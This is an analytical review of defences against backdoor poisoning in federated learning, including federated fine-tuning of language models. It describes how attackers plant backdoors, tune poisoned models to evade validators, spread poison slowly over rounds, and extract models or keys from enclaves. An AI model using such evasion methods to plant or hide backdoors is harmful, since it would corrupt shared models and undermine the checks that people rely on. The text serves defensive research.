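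The closest working example of loss-based validation for language models comes from training over the internet by volunteers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that pays people in cryptocurrency for useful updates. Anyone may join. A validator measures how much participant $p$'s update lowers the loss on a random batch $D$ of training text:

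$$\mathrm{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta_p$ is the update to subtract from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the validator's step. This measure is the same as FLShield's, except that it does not separate classes or mix models.

The lack of mixing makes the scores noisy. Lidin and colleagues found that a participant working the same way could get very different scores in neighbouring rounds. A large $\beta$ also made the rankings inconsistent, so they used a smaller step than in training. In each round, validators ranked only five participants and used the result to adjust long-term ratings, much as a chess federation does after a tournament. The system then combined the updates of the 15 highest-rated participants.

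Gauntlet deals with noise by collecting results over many rounds, whereas FLShield combines many clients in one round. Ratings suit participants who stay and want to be paid. They are less useful against the attacker described by Kabir and colleagues, whose fake clients leave after a single attack, although a newcomer would still need a high rating before its update counted. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour. They also acknowledge that one enormous update could do damage before the sender's rating fell, and they scale all updates to the same length to reduce this risk.

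Validators in Gauntlet must also catch participants who copy somebody else's update, since all updates are public. Each participant must train on its own assigned portion of text, and the validator compares how much the update improves the model on that portion and on other text. The improvement should usually be larger on the assigned portion if the participant trained on it, but not if the participant copied the update.

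*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later used the method at a much larger scale, training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, again with open participation. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored lower, with 80.6% against 84.3%. Loss-based scoring is therefore practical for large language models and does not seem to prevent good training. However, these benchmarks could not reveal a backdoor, so they provide little evidence of how well the scoring resists a careful attacker.

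Gauntlet also avoids the main difficulty of federated learning because its training text is public, so validators can test an update without private data. Lidin and colleagues assume that all participants train on data from the same distribution. Hospitals training a language model on patients' notes could not rely on either condition.

Private text of this kind is more likely to be used for fine-tuning, in which clients adapt an existing language model to their own needs. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that fine-tuning typically makes only a small number of updates to the original model, so poisoned examples can have a significant effect. Recent defences for this setting mostly inspect updates instead of asking clients to test models:

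- *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier trained beforehand to recognise malicious updates. With 30% of clients malicious, its best variant improved one safety measure by 52.7% relative to Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates. The test used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.
- *FedLNS* (2026) has the server examine changes in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the model and contain relatively few parameters. It is aimed at clients who train the model on wrong answers.

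These methods use fewer resources than sending a language model to validators, and they do not require predefined classes. But a probe must be trained on examples of malicious updates, so it may miss attacks that look different from those examples. Testing a model's answers would avoid this weakness if the validators had suitable questions and could recognise bad answers.

*ProtegoFed* (2026) raises a problem for validation that is easy to overlook in image classification. It assumes that poisoned examples are scattered through clients' own instruction data, the pairs of requests and answers used to fine-tune a chat model, so even an honest client may hold poisoned data. If such clients acted as validators, a backdoored model could get a lower loss than a clean one on the poisoned examples, and so a better score. In *ProtegoFed*, clients share summaries of their data's features to defend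 against the poison together, because one client's data may not be enough. A version of FLShield for language models would probably need a similar cleaning step before even honest validators would be reliable.

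## Can validators catch a backdoor whose trigger they have never seen?

Honest validators can't measure a backdoor's accuracy because only the attacker knows the trigger and the intended answer, and the validators have few or no examples containing the trigger. They can only run the model on their ordinary data and look for the backdoor's side effects. BaFFLe checks the model's mistakes, FLShield checks its loss, and CrowdGuard compares the models' internal activations.

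### The side-effect argument

Andreina and colleagues start from the fact that the attacker doesn't know the validators' private data. The attacker can choose a backdoor that is hard to detect, and the defenders don't know what it is, but a poisoned model that behaves well on the attacker's examples may still make odd mistakes on the validators' data.

For this to protect the global model, four things have to be true:

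- Training the backdoor changes how the model treats ordinary inputs.
- The change is larger than the differences that honest training produces from round to round.
- It shows up in data that enough of the validators hold.
- The attacker can't remove it before submitting the model.

The first premise is plausible because a neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs. A car in front of a striped wall has wheels and windows like any other car, so training the model to call it a bird may also make the model less sure about other cars. When Andreina and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models on CIFAR-10, they saw the backdoored models' error rate jump for one or a few classes. But they note that an attacker who could tune the backdoor on the validators' own data might avoid causing such a jump.

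The second and third premises depend on the size of the side effect. Suppose a backdoor makes the model mistake one ordinary plane in 200 for a truck, and each of ten validators has 50 pictures of planes. Each validator then has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one extra mistake. The chance that five or more of the ten see one is about 5%, and a single extra mistake would hardly look suspicious. Counting mistakes can therefore miss a weak side effect even when the validators have plenty of data between them. Loss and hidden-layer outputs can reveal smaller changes, because they can shift on every example even when the model's answer stays the same.

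### Backdoors that use rare inputs

An edge-case backdoor uses inputs that are rare in the clients' data but that a clean model would usually classify correctly. In the standard example, the attacker labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks and does not relabel other planes.

Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, compares this kind of backdoor with two other kinds of attack. One relabels an ordinary class, such as dogs, so any validator with pictures of dogs can see the damage. The other uses objects that belong to none of the classes in the honest clients' data. Neves took this idea from a crash in which a Tesla sped up and hit a camel, possibly because its training data included no camels. An attacker could cause such a mistake deliberately. Neves considers this kind of attack probably the stealthiest, since developers don't think about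 such inputs.

Rare inputs weaken the side-effect argument because the model can learn the attacker's label for them with less disturbance to common inputs. Rarity also helps the backdoor last. When an attacker relabels images of dogs, honest clients' updates keep training the model on the correct label, but few or none of those clients have images of Southwest planes with which to correct a false label.

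Kabir and colleagues tested FLShield against the Southwest backdoor and one that labels green cars as birds. The table shows backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Southwest planes as trucks | Green cars as birds |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.71% | 100% |
| FLShield, clusters | 9.18% | 0% |
| FLShield, per client | 7.65% | 0% |
| All malicious updates removed | 8.67% | 0% |

Both versions of FLShield did about as well as removing every malicious update by hand. Even with those updates removed, the model classified about 9% of the planes as trucks, presumably because those pictures are hard for a clean model to classify. The four figures in the Southwest column all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 196. If the test set had 196 pictures, the two versions differed by only three.

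This is good evidence that validators can catch a backdoor without having anything like the trigger in their data. BaFFLe's results also support this, since none of its validators had pictures of cars in front of stripes. But the attackers in these FLShield tests used a published attack method and did not tune their models to get past the validators.

### How CrowdGuard looks inside the models

Phillip Rieger, Torsten Krauß and colleagues presented *CrowdGuard* at the NDSS security conference in 2024. They argue that an attacker may be able to add a backdoor without changing the model's answers on ordinary inputs, but not without changing how at least some neurons behave in the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the input and the answer. Their validators therefore record the output of every layer, since an attacker could hide the backdoor in any layers left unchecked.

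Each validator receives all the models submitted in the round, inside protected hardware that is meant to stop it from reading them. It runs them and the current global model on its own data. Write $h_l(M,x)$ for the output of layer $l$ when model $M$ processes example $x$. For the model $L_m$ from client $m$, the validator calculates how far that output has moved from the global model's:

$$d_{m,l}(x) = \mathrm{dist}\big(h_l(L_m,x),\ h_l(G,x)\big)$$

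It does this with two distance measures. Cosine distance reflects changes in the output's direction, and Euclidean distance also reflects changes in its length. For example, if a layer's output goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the cosine distance is 0 and the Euclidean distance is 1.

These distances alone didn't clearly separate poisoned models from honest ones, so the validator compares each with the distance for its own model $L_v$, which it trusts:

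$$r_{m,l}(x) = \frac{d_{m,l}(x)}{d_{v,l}(x)}$$

It then subtracts 1, squares the result while keeping its sign, and averages over its examples of each class $k$:

$$H_{m,l,k} = \frac{1}{|D_{v,k}|}\sum_{x \in D_{v,k}} \mathrm{sign}\big(r_{m,l}(x)-1\big)\,\big(r_{m,l}(x)-1\big)^2$$

Rieger and colleagues call this the Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric. Squaring makes large differences stand out. Suppose the validator's own model moved a layer's output by 0.20, another honest model by 0.22, and a poisoned one by 0.30. The ratios to the validator's change are 1.1 and 1.5, giving scores of 0.01 and 0.25. A model that moved the output by only 0.10 would score −0.25, so changing too little can also look suspicious.

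The CIFAR-10 network has five hidden-layer outputs and a final one. A validator with pictures from all ten classes therefore gets 60 numbers per submitted model for each type of distance. It keeps the classes separate because pictures of the same class tend to produce similar signals in the network, which makes an unusual signal easier to see.

### Removing suspect models step by step

To decide which models are suspicious, the validator first reduces each model's measurements to a single number using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the combination of measurements along which the models differ most. In the experiments, this combination accounted for more than 65% of the variation among models, and usually more than 80%.

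CrowdGuard assumes that most models are honest, and therefore that the median model is too. If all the models are honest, those above the median should be spread out much like those below it. Poisoned models would usually stretch one side. The validator uses three statistical tests to check whether the two sides differ in mean, variance or overall distribution shape. It also applies two common rules for spotting single outliers, because one extreme model may hardly affect the other tests.

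If any of these checks finds a problem, the validator splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It then recalculates the scores for the rest and repeats the checks until they find no problems. In the main experiment, nine of the 20 models were poisoned, and only honest models remained by the third round of checks.

Repeating the split helps when attackers plant different backdoors. Suppose three models have a backdoor with a very strong effect and three others have one with a weaker effect. The first split may isolate only the strong group and leave the weaker one among the honest models. The weaker group stands out more once the strong group is removed.

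The validator runs this procedure once for each type of distance and votes against every model removed in either run. The server combines the votes by clustering them, which also protects against validators who lie.

Running so many checks risks false alarms. If the scores of 20 honest models followed a bell curve, the usual boxplot rule for outliers would flag at least one of them in more than a tenth of cases. Rieger and colleagues set a strict significance level of 0.01 for the three tests, and they stop the procedure once it has removed just under half of the models. They added this limit because a few experiments had produced obvious false alarms. The strict significance level also makes the tests less likely to detect poisoned models, so they are wrong to say that it makes CrowdGuard more sensitive.

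### What lies behind the 100% rates

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard removed every poisoned model and kept every honest one in nearly every experiment, giving true positive and true negative rates of 100%. The standard setup had 20 clients with 2,560 CIFAR-10 pictures each. Nine of the clients were malicious and poisoned a tenth of their training data to make the model misclassify cars in front of a striped background. Each client's data came from a single class, which is nearly as non-IID as data can be. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

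| What they changed | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Clients' data | From one class per client to evenly mixed; two main classes; Dirichlet and normal distributions |
| Share of each attacker's data that was poisoned | 10% to 90% |
| Malicious clients among 20 | 5% to 45% |
| Malicious clients among 100 | 1% to 49% |
| Attack | Pixel pattern, striped background, a whole class relabelled, two backdoors at once, two untargeted attacks |
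| Dataset | CIFAR-10 and MNIST |

In another test, each of ten clients held a different class and four of them were malicious. CrowdGuard again made no mistakes. It also accepted every model in a test with no attackers in which 40% of the clients shared the same main class, a group that a filter might easily mistake for colluding attackers.

The one exception was the first round of training from a randomly initialised model. Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted all the models, but their table gives a true negative rate of 0%, which would mean it rejected all the honest ones. The backdoor did not take hold in that round, and CrowdGuard detected every poisoned model from the next round on.

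Catching all nine attackers in a single round would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72%. But the researchers got the same result in more than 50 settings, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The bigger uncertainty is how well these settings represent other attacks, because they are mostly variations on one attack, one dataset and one small network, and none of them uses an edge-case backdoor.

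Each malicious model also had a backdoor accuracy of 100% before the server combined it with the others, and Rieger and colleagues attribute the abnormal signals to this. An attacker who settled for a small gain in each round might produce a weaker signal.

They also compared CrowdGuard with six other defences over a single round of the standard setup. Backdoor accuracy was 80% with no defence, 100% with Zhao and colleagues' grouped testing, and 0% with CrowdGuard. CrowdGuard left main accuracy at 62%, the same as without an attack. The median also stopped the backdoor but cut main accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to grouped testing, which needs several clients with each class, but this setup had about two. Every backdoor accuracy was 0%, 80% or 100%, which suggests very few test pictures had the trigger.

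CrowdGuard needs an honest majority in each round, and it needs the backdoor to change the hidden layers' outputs on ordinary inputs, so Rieger and colleagues overstate their case when they say it works "without making assumptions about the attack or data scenarios". The experiments support the second condition for the attacks tested, but they don't prove that it always holds. In principle, some neurons could stay inactive on every ordinary input and respond only to the trigger, and a validator without triggered examples could not detect the backdoor from their outputs. Such neurons may be hard to train and to keep intact while the server averages many models, but this practical obstacle doesn't guarantee that an attacker will fail.

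### Attackers who tune their models to pass

The last premise of the side-effect argument is that an attacker can't remove the side effects in advance. Andreina and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew BaFFLe's method and settings. The attacker adjusted the poisoned model until it passed BaFFLe's check on the attacker's own data, then submitted it. The table shows the share of attacks that went undetected on CIFAR-10.

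| Data held by clients and server | Attack | Clients vote | Server alone | Clients and server vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% and 10% | Tuned to pass | 11.1% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 95% and 5% | Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% and 5% | Tuned to pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% and 1% | Ordinary | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% and 1% | Tuned to pass | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

Andreina and colleagues summarise the detection rate for tuned attacks as 95% to 100%. The clients alone missed 11.1% in one setting, but they missed only about 4% on average across the three settings, which fits that range. The percentages are all multiples of one ninth, so each row may cover only nine attacks. The clients also missed an ordinary attack in a setting where they caught every tuned one, which was probably chance.

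The server did worse against tuned attacks than the clients did, even when it held about ten times as much data as any one of them. This fits the side-effect argument, since a model that happens to pass validation on one private dataset is less likely to pass on several. Most of the tuned models received five or more votes against them.

How well this protects a real system depends on what data the attacker can get. Andreina and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to have data representative of all the clients. That seems right for a group of hospitals with confidential records, but it is less convincing for ordinary photographs or handwriting, because the attacker can collect many similar examples from public sources. Kabir and colleagues assume that the attacker's fake clients have data from the same distribution as the honest ones, which is the safer assumption for a defender.

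Rieger and colleagues retested BaFFLe against an attacker whose training objective penalized unusual models, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack. BaFFLe failed, and the backdoor reached an accuracy of 80%, while CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model in the same setting. Rieger and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that BaFFLe checks only the model's outputs, which an attacker will always try to keep normal.

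The retest conditions were hard on BaFFLe, though. The retest began at round 100, after which BaFFLe had 30 clean rounds to learn what normal changes look like. In their own tests on an immature model, Andreina and colleagues started the defence only after 500 rounds, when the model was becoming more stable. The retest shows that BaFFLe can fail early in training, but it doesn't overturn the good results on a mature model. It was also run by the designers of a rival defence.

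Rieger and colleagues tried several ways of getting past CrowdGuard itself:

- The attacker kept the poisoned model's parameters close to those of the global model while training the backdoor.
- The attacker trained an honest model first, then trained the poisoned model to imitate its hidden-layer outputs.
- Two groups of attackers poisoned different shares of their data, 10% and 30%, so that their models would not all look alike.

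None of these got a poisoned model accepted. The researchers tested the first attack at nine strengths and made it part of their standard setup because it was harder to detect than the second. This is a little surprising, since only the second directly targeted what CrowdGuard measures. Imitating hidden layers on other people's data may be difficult, or the researchers' version of the second attack may not have been very good. A specialist focused only on breaking CrowdGuard might do better.

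The conference slides for *CrowdGuard* also state that the attacker has no access to honest clients' models. An attacker who obtained them could see how much honest models differ in that round and try to make the poisoned model fall in the middle of that range. CrowdGuard's protected hardware is supposed to prevent this, so detecting backdoors depends partly on keeping the models secret.

### How much poison can get through?

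Kabir and colleagues also asked how much an attacker would have to weaken the attack to pass FLShield. They varied the number of triggered examples in each batch of 64. A batch is the group of examples that a client processes before it adjusts its model. The attackers used the pixel pattern split into four parts.

The more triggered examples a batch contained, the lower FLShield scored the malicious mixtures. Mixtures ranked in the top half, and so passed, only when there were extremely few triggered examples. But with fewer than eight per batch, the backdoor didn't work even on an undefended system. At four per batch, its accuracy there was 3.31%, close to the roughly 3% measured with every malicious update removed.

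Kabir and colleagues attribute the falling scores to triggered examples taking the place of clean ones. A batch with 16 triggered examples has room for only 48 clean ones, so the model learns less about its ordinary task, and the validators measure a smaller improvement in loss. This would also help to explain why FLShield stopped the Southwest backdoor. The validators didn't need pictures of Southwest planes, because they could detect that the attackers' models had learned less from the other images.

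However, this side effect arises partly because the experiment fixed how attackers train. Attackers control their own training and can add triggered examples without giving up clean ones. The effect may also fade as the global model matures, because honest updates then improve the model only slightly, and a malicious update that improves it less no longer stands out. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between passing validation and planting a working backdoor, but only for one kind of backdoor and one way of training it.

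The experiment's results may also depend on the trigger, because triggers that are easier for a model to learn may need fewer poisoned examples. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, cites work showing that fixed triggers often fail as the global model changes during training, which gives attackers a reason to adapt the trigger to the model. If an adapted trigger needs only three or four triggered examples per batch instead of eight, the backdoor might pass FLShield's test and still work. The experiment used a fixed trigger, so it can't rule this out.

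### Attacks spread over many rounds

An attacker can also plant the backdoor a little at a time. BaFFLe, CrowdGuard and FLShield all measure how much a model differs from a recent global model. If each round's change is small enough to pass, the slightly poisoned model becomes part of the baseline for later rounds.

Whether patience pays depends on how quickly honest training removes the backdoor. As a rough model, suppose the attacker adds $g$ percentage points of backdoor accuracy in each round and honest training removes a fraction $f$ of what is already there. Backdoor accuracy $b$ then changes according to

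$$b_{t+1} = (1-f)\,b_t + g$$

and levels off at $g/f$. If the attacker adds two points per round and honest training removes 20%, the backdoor never gets beyond 10%. If honest training removes only 2%, it reaches about 64% after 50 rounds and continues to rise towards 100%. Real training is less regular than this, but the model shows why a dose that fails with one backdoor could succeed with another that honest clients rarely correct.

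Kabir and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that patient attackers would fail. Their attacks on the loan records lasted 100 rounds, with about 40% of the clients malicious. If the experiment with different doses ran for a similar time, four triggered examples per batch were too few even with many rounds and many malicious clients. But the trigger was a pixel pattern, and Kabir and colleagues do not report the same experiment for Southwest planes.

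Neves studied a patient attack strategy called MIGO, which starts late in training, when honest updates have become small and no longer erase a backdoor quickly. Malicious clients then send a series of small updates that stay within the range expected of honest ones. Neves tested MIGO on five datasets with the three kinds of backdoor described earlier, none of which requires altering the input. Backdoor accuracy exceeded 90% while the model still did its main task well, and the backdoor often remained long after the attack stopped.

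Neves reports that MIGO could evade ten defences and planted the backdoor in every case if the attack lasted long enough. An attacker with only 0.1% of the clients could succeed given enough rounds. Some of the defences Neves discusses work as CrowdGuard does, by running models on the clients' data and comparing the outputs of all the layers. These findings seriously challenge the idea that an attack weak enough to pass must also be too weak to matter. Neves is an independent researcher, but has an interest in showing that a new attack works.

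Rieger and colleagues would reply that an attacker who holds back too much fails to train the backdoor properly, so averaging with honest models removes what little the model learned of it. This is reasonable for a single round, and their experiments support it, but it doesn't address an attacker who returns in the next round and starts from a global model that already contains part of the backdoor.

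The attacker also doesn't always have to return. The survey describes an attack called Chameleon, which aims to make backdoors persist after the malicious clients have left. Validators who test only new changes would then miss the backdoor, because it would already be in the model they compare those changes against.

Validators could also compare each new model with a much older one, so that many small malicious changes would add up to a visible difference. But honest training also changes the model over that period, and validators would have to tell the two apart without knowing the trigger.

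## What do validators learn about other clients' data, and can it be hidden?

To look for backdoors, CrowdGuard's validators run models that other clients have just trained, and FLShield's validators run mixtures of such models. Clients in ordinary federated learning never receive these models or mixtures, so only the server could try gradient inversion on one client's update. Having clients do the testing can let every validator try this too.

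How much validators see depends on the design. BaFFLe's validators test the combined model, which every client receives anyway, so they learn little new. FedReview sends every update to every reviewer. If it picks ten reviewers at random and 10% of clients are malicious, there is a 65% chance that at least one reviewer is malicious and can read all of that round's updates.

A validator can subtract the global model from a client's model to get the update it needs for gradient inversion. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues have doubts about this attack, but not when the attacker already knows the statistical distribution of the client's data well. Validators often do, because they hold the same kind of data. For example, one hospital's scans may be a good guide to another's.

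Adding random noise to the models would hide some of this information. Zhao and colleagues rely on differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit how much any one example can affect what others see. Rieger and colleagues object that the noise also distorts the validators' results, and that the right amount is hard to find. In their comparison of defences, one based on differential privacy lowered accuracy on the main task from 61.5% to 50.6% and did not weaken the backdoor. That defence used noise to fight poisoning, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much noise added for privacy would reduce accuracy.

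FLShield, CrowdGuard and SLVR all avoid adding noise. FLShield relies on mixing, CrowdGuard on protected hardware and SLVR on encryption.

### Can an attacker reconstruct images from a mixture?

Kabir and colleagues ran a gradient inversion attack from 2020 on 50 CIFAR-10 images. They gave the attacker either a single client's gradient or one of FLShield's cluster mixtures. In some tests the attacker also knew the images' labels, and in the tests that were hardest for the defence it knew the batch normalisation statistics too, which describe the average and spread of the signals inside the network.

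They compared each reconstruction with the original using LPIPS, a score based on the features a trained image network finds in the two pictures. A score of 0 means the pictures match, and a higher score means the reconstruction looks less like the original, so less has leaked.

| What the attacker received | Batch size | Best image, no extra knowledge | Best image, labels and statistics known | Average, labels and statistics known |
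|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client's gradient | 16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Cluster mixture | 16 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Cluster mixture | 32 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

With the strongest attacker, the best image reconstructed from a mixture of batches of 16 was slightly less accurate than the average image reconstructed from a single client. The average scores differ by only 0.15, but the best image matters more for privacy because one leaked scan exposes a patient even if most other reconstructions fail. The scores for a single client's images also varied over three times as much as those for the mixtures, since some images came out almost intact while many did not.

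The best image was slightly closer to the original with batches of 32 than with batches of 16, even though a larger batch should make the attack harder. So differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

The single-client result may overstate the danger in practice. The attack needs small batches to succeed, so Kabir and colleagues used batches of 16 images, whereas clients in their poisoning experiments trained with batches of 64. A real update also combines the effects of many batches. However, attacks have improved since 2020, as SPEAR++ shows.

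Mixing plausibly helps because the attacker has to account for the combined effect of many more images. If five clients each contribute a batch of 16 images, the mixture reflects 80, and many different sets of images could produce nearly the same average.

The evidence is weaker for the per-client mixtures, in which one client's update has a quarter of the weight. Kabir and colleagues published reconstructed images for rounds with 25 and 50 clients and called them unrecognisable, but they gave no LPIPS scores, so readers have to judge mainly by eye.

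The experiments also tested only reconstruction, and only on images. They did not measure membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, or property inference, which reveals facts about a dataset as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain disease. Neither attack needs a recognisable picture, and membership alone may be sensitive for a loan applicant or a patient. The experiments are good evidence that mixing defeats one well-known attack, but they don't justify the broader claim that mixtures are safe from inference attacks.

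### Can validators undo the mixing?

FLShield's validators often see more than one mixture of client updates. In small systems, one validator may test several, and an attacker with many fake clients can pool the mixtures they receive. Several mixtures of the same updates could reveal more than any one of them alone.

The simplest case is a round in which all $n$ updates have the same length and are equally similar to each other. Write $D_i$ for the difference between client $i$'s mixture and the global model. This is $(1-\tau)$ times the client's own update plus $\tau$ times the average of the others. The average of all the $D_i$ then equals the average of all the updates, $\bar U$, and a little algebra gives

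$$U_i = \bar U + \frac{D_i - \bar U}{1-\tau-\frac{\tau}{n-1}}$$

With 25 clients and FLShield's value of 0.75 for $\tau$, the denominator is 0.21875. Suppose the clients change a parameter by 0.10 on average, but one hospital changes it by 0.50. That hospital's mixture changes it by 0.1875. An attacker who has all 25 mixtures can average them to get 0.10, subtract that from the hospital's mixture to get 0.0875, and divide by the denominator to find that the hospital's change was 0.40 above average. Repeating this for every parameter recovers the hospital's whole update, which the attacker can then use for gradient inversion.

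Real updates differ in length and similarity, so the attacker would have to estimate the weights and might recover the updates only roughly. It is unclear how well the attack would work in practice, and Kabir and colleagues report no test that combines several mixtures. The risk is greatest in the small systems for which they recommend per-client mixtures, because each validator there is likely to test more mixtures.

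Cluster mixtures don't overlap, so attackers can't compare them in this way. Small clusters are still a risk. If a cluster contains only an attacker and one honest client, the mixture is the average $A$ of their updates, and the attacker can calculate the honest client's update as $2A - U_{\text{attacker}}$. The server could refuse to send out mixtures of fewer than, say, five clients, but it would then have to merge unusual clients with others, which makes the mixtures less useful for finding poison.

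### FLShield's option against a curious server

Mixing does not hide anything from FLShield's own server, which receives every update before it blends them. For clients who don't trust the server, Kabir and colleagues propose adding an external server run by a third party. Each client splits its update into two parts that add up to the original:

$$U_i = U_i^a + U_i^b$$

The client picks one part at random, so neither part is informative alone, and sends one to each server. The servers then build the mixtures using secure two-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. After the validators report back, the servers use the same method to clip and average the accepted updates.

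Using two servers protects the updates from either server alone, as long as the two don't collude. It doesn't reduce what validators can learn, because they still receive the mixtures in readable form. An operator also needs to find an independent organisation that the clients trust. Kabir and colleagues say that the extra running time is acceptable but give no measurements. Comparing or clustering updates in this way takes much more computation than adding them up, so the method needs testing before anyone relies on it.

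### How CrowdGuard locks the models away

CrowdGuard gives validators complete, unmixed models but tries to stop the validators' owners from reading them. It uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas inside a processor. A program runs there in an enclave, and the rest of the computer, including the operating system, is not supposed to be able to read the enclave's memory. Intel, AMD, ARM and Nvidia all have versions.

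Another computer can check an enclave remotely before sending it anything. This check, called attestation, confirms that the hardware is genuine and that the enclave is running the agreed program. *CrowdGuard* uses enclaves on both sides:

1. Each client starts an enclave on its own machine and gives it the client's private data. The server checks these enclaves, and the clients check the server's enclave.
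2. The clients train their models, encrypt them and send them to the server's enclave.
3. The server's enclave passes the models on to the clients' enclaves, which run the hidden-layer test and return votes.
4. The server's enclave removes the rejected models, averages the rest and releases the new global model.

If the hardware works as intended, neither the server's operator nor the other clients can see a client's model. Clients get the privacy of secure aggregation, and the server's enclave can still remove individual models. Validation can also cover every layer of each client's model, without the dilution that mixing causes.

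An enclave keeps models secret, but it does not stop a malicious client from producing a false vote. Attestation shows which program is running, not whether its input is genuine, so the client can give its enclave false data.

### What if someone breaks into an enclave?

Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, which are indirect clues such as how a program uses the processor's cache. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge these attacks but exclude them from their threat model. They argue that existing ones extract less than 100 bytes per second, which is negligible compared with the size of a neural network.

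This argument works well for large models. A version of ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11.2 million parameters. At four bytes each, copying them would take over five days, and by then the federation would probably have moved on to another round. But LeNet-5, a small network often used for handwritten digits, has about 60,000 parameters, and copying them would take only 40 minutes. An attacker also may not need the whole model. In the text model described by McMahan and colleagues, a small part of an update can show that a user typed a particular word.

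The argument is weakest for cryptographic keys. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so an attacker copying close to 100 bytes per second could steal it in less than a second. Rieger and colleagues write that one kind of stolen key would let the attacker decrypt models on their way to the enclave, and another would let it pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave, which would break the protection completely. They reply that researchers keep developing defences, such as encryption code whose timing doesn't depend on the key. That is true, but each client has to install the right defences before an attacker finds a way around them.

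CrowdGuard also sends every model to every client's enclave, so breaking into one enclave exposes them all. If each of 20 enclaves has an independent 1% chance of being broken into, there is an 18% chance that at least one will expose all the models. The chances may not be independent, since a flaw in a popular processor would affect many clients at once. The attacker may also own the machine, which gives them plenty of time and physical access.

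The design seems reasonable for a few hospitals or banks that largely trust each other and want to protect their data from curious staff. It is harder to rely on when anyone can join. Many phones have suitable hardware, but Rieger and colleagues note that manufacturers restrict what can run on it. The server could choose validators only from clients with working enclaves, but then honest clients might no longer be a majority of the validators. Every participant also has to trust the chip makers. Intel, which makes the hardware used in the experiments, helped fund the research.

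### How SLVR computes on data that nobody can read

SLVR, which Choi and colleagues published in February 2025, uses secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols that let several parties calculate a result from private inputs without learning anything else. A small group of computers, called computing nodes here, does the validators' work on hidden data. The nodes could be servers run by different organisations, or clients chosen for the job.

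The basic tool is secret sharing. Suppose a client wants to hide the number 42 from three nodes, and everyone agrees to keep only the last two digits of any sum. The client picks two random numbers, 17 and 88, and chooses 37 as the third, because 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, which ends in 42. It gives each node one of the three numbers, called a share. Any one or two of these shares could belong to any secret number from 0 to 99.

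The nodes can still calculate with the shares. If another client splits the number 5 into 60, 21 and 24, each node adds the two shares it holds. The nodes get 77, 9 and 61, which add up to 147. The last two digits are 47, the sum of the two secrets. Multiplication is harder and requires the nodes to exchange messages. Together, addition and multiplication are enough to run a neural network on hidden data.

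SLVR's implementation uses a variant called replicated secret sharing, in which each of three nodes holds two of the three shares. Two dishonest nodes could therefore combine their shares and recover everything. Choi and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest, which with three nodes means at most one.

### From hidden updates to a new global model

At the start of each round, every client trains as usual. It then secret-shares its update with the nodes, along with a few of its training examples for testing other clients' models. In the running-time tests, each client supplied ten examples.

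The nodes draw a separate check committee for each client. If the operator expects at most $m_c$ malicious clients, the committee has $2m_c+1$ members, so most of them must be honest. With 100 clients and up to 10 attackers, each committee has 21 members. The members only supply hidden examples, and the nodes test the model on them.

For client $i$'s model and committee member $j$'s examples $D_j$, the nodes calculate

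$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{acc}(L_i, D_j) - \mathrm{acc}(G, D_j)$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of examples that a model classifies correctly. If the previous global model gets seven out of ten right and the client's model gets eight, the score is 0.1. The nodes sort the 21 scores, drop the five highest and five lowest, and average the remaining 11. All this happens on shares, so no node sees a score.

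Meanwhile, the nodes calculate the length of each update and set a limit at a fixed multiple of the median length. Choi and colleagues added this limit because accuracy is an unstable guide early in training, though the accuracy test becomes more informative as the model improves.

The nodes then rank the clients by their average scores and keep the top $1-m_c/m$, where $m$ is the number of clients. With 10 possible attackers among 100 clients, they keep 90. Each client ends up with a hidden value $b_i$, which is 1 if its update is in the top 90 and within the length limit, and 0 otherwise. The nodes multiply each update by this value and add up the results:

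$$\sum_i b_i\,U_i$$

The server learns only this combined update. Nobody learns who passed, what anyone scored or what the length limit was. Keeping the limit secret also makes the defence a little stronger, because an attacker cannot aim just below a published number. The attacker can still estimate the limit from the updates that its own clients would have sent if they were honest.

Choi and colleagues contrast this with protocols such as RoFL and EIFFeL, in which each client proves in encrypted form that its update satisfies a rule, such as a limit on length. Those proofs keep the update private but cannot show how well it works on other clients' data. SLVR can measure that because the nodes hold hidden inputs from many clients.

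### How strong is the guarantee?

Choi and colleagues sketch a proof that dishonest nodes learn nothing about honest clients' updates or examples beyond what the final result reveals. This holds even if the nodes break the rules, provided they are a minority and the underlying operations are secure against cheating. Such nodes can stop the calculation, but they cannot get the others to accept a wrong answer.

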